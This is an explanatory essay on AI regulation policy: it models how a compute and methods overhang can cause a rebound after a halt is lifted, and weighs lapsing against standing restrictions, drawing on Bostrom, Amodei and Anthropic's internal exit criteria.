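Laboratories kept working under the 1976 guidelines, so NIH could learn from their results and from the tests it commissioned. The gain-of-function pause stopped the funded experiments, and the change by its end was procedural. An AI regulator who wants evidence for lifting a control should prefer containing research to halting it where the danger allows.

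### Rebound and overhang

Lifting a restriction may bring a burst of progress faster than any before it. This rebound happens because chips and research methods accumulate while a developer cannot use them. AI policy researchers call the unused stock an overhang.

Suppose a regulator halts a developer's automated research for six months after a security incident. Without controls, the developer progresses at twice the normal pace, which is below the trigger of 3 for a computing cap on the ladder described earlier. During the halt it keeps buying chips and its staff keep finding better methods, so that half of the progress it would have made is ready to use when the halt ends. That is 6 × 2 × ½ = 6 months of normal progress. If the developer uses the stock within two months, its pace is

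2 + 6/2 = 5

which is the ladder's trigger for another halt.

More generally, let g be the pace without controls, m the length of the halt in months, f the share of progress that accumulates, and k the number of months over which the developer uses it. The pace after release is g + fgm/k. It stays below a trigger T only if

k > fgm / (T − g)

In this case k must be more than 6/(3 − 2) = 6 months, so the regulator would have to spread the release over a period at least as long as the halt.

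Rebound differs from the feedback that made the automation index cycle between 35 and 55. In that case the developer's normal level was already above the trigger, whereas here it is below and the halt causes the second breach. A wider band would not prevent this breach, because the pace is zero during the halt and rises above the trigger afterward.

Bostrom argues that an overhang would be dangerous. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could produce explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress, and people would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary consumer computers could run dangerous models, and nobody could then control them. Zach Stein-Perlman similarly objects that limits on finished models would lead developers to store up improvements.

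The argument against a large overhang is that a restriction also slows the buildup of chips and research methods. Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them, and a long halt would lower the earnings they expect. Bostrom lists a recession among the possible effects of a pause, and a recession would leave fewer new chips available at the end. Many research methods also need to be tested in large experiments, which a computing cap would prevent. If only a tenth of the lost progress accumulated in the example, the pace after the cap was lifted would be 2.6, and the cap would not return.

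No pause at an AI developer has lasted long enough to show what share of progress is stored during a pause. Under the example's assumptions, OpenAI's two-week pause would have stored only about two weeks of normal progress, too little to detect in noisy measurements. The share probably depends on what the regulator restricts.

| Restriction | What accumulates | Likely rebound |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on training larger models | Chips, and methods that developers test on smaller models | Large |
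| A cap on computing power for capability research | Chips, and ideas that nobody has tested at scale | Moderate |
| A waiting period before a new model may do research | Mostly ideas for using that model | Small |

If the overhang is large, the regulator should raise the permitted computing power in steps. If it is small, steps only add months of delay, so the regulator should lift the restriction all at once unless each step provides useful evidence. A regulator who doesn't know the size of the overhang could start with one step and measure the developer's pace. A sudden jump in that pace would be a reason to make the later steps smaller and further apart.

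An overhang also affects whether a halt should be extended by another month. In the example, each extra month of the halt adds a month of normal progress to the overhang. Bostrom expects safety work on a finished system to be very productive for weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and slower after that. Late in a long halt, another month could therefore add more danger through rebound than it removes through better safeguards, even if the halt had no other drawbacks.

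### Who has to show what?

If nobody decides whether to keep a restriction, the default applies. The burden of proof falls on the people who want to keep the restriction if it lapses unless an official renews it, and on the developer if it stays in force until someone shows that lifting it is safe.

Suppose nobody acts for M months. A restriction that lapses risks a false release, with an expected harm of pH, where p is the chance that the danger remains. A restriction that stands costs c for each of the M months. Lapsing is the better default if

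M > pH / c

If p is 5%, H is 100 and c is 1, lapsing is better when officials would otherwise do nothing for more than five months. If H is 1,000, the threshold rises to 50 months, which is longer than the whole gain-of-function pause.

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect officials to leave a restriction in place for a long time. First, people often care much more about an immediate downside than a distant one, so an official who always means to lift the restriction next month may never do it. Second, even if each generation of officials plans for it to be lifted decades later, their successors may have their own reasons for delay. A pause that governments presented as brief could then become a permanent ban.

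The main argument for a standing restriction is that developers hold most of the evidence. If a restriction will lapse anyway, a developer gains little by helping officials understand its models. A standing restriction gives it a reason to show that its safeguards work. Letting a restriction lapse also does more damage when the harm it is meant to prevent is irreversible, because renewing the restriction would not undo that harm.

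In the spring of 2026, Anthropic applied a standing rule to its own staff. Nobody on a reassigned team was to return to their usual work until the team had met strict exit criteria. Most teams had done so by early summer, so such a restriction need not last forever if people know in advance what will end it. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and judged the results itself, and it published neither the criteria nor the results. Exit criteria can also cover only the dangers that people think of when writing them, and this effort overlooked the testing of models, especially by outside companies, which is where the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened.

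Bostrom thinks a rule that allows AI development once it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that officials would struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough. If nobody can meet a criterion, or tell whether somebody has, the restriction becomes permanent even if nobody intended that. The bill that Casar and Sanders introduced in September would make part of its ban permanent.

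Amodei's proposals use both defaults. The waiting period lapses unless an agency extends it, whereas the block on models above a set capability level stands until safety has caught up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency would set these levels and that Amodei gives no values for them. It adds that Amodei regards Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company has kept the right to end them without having to meet any burden of proof.

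A regulator could also make the default apply to one step at a time. A developer would submit evidence that its safeguards work, and the regulator would have to accept it or publish reasons for refusing within, say, 60 days. If the regulator missed the deadline, a computing cap would replace the halt, and the cap and audits would remain in force. Suppose a mistaken move from a halt to a cap would cause harm of 20 instead of 100. With the same 5% chance and monthly cost of 1, letting the halt lapse would be the better default if officials would otherwise do nothing for more than a month.
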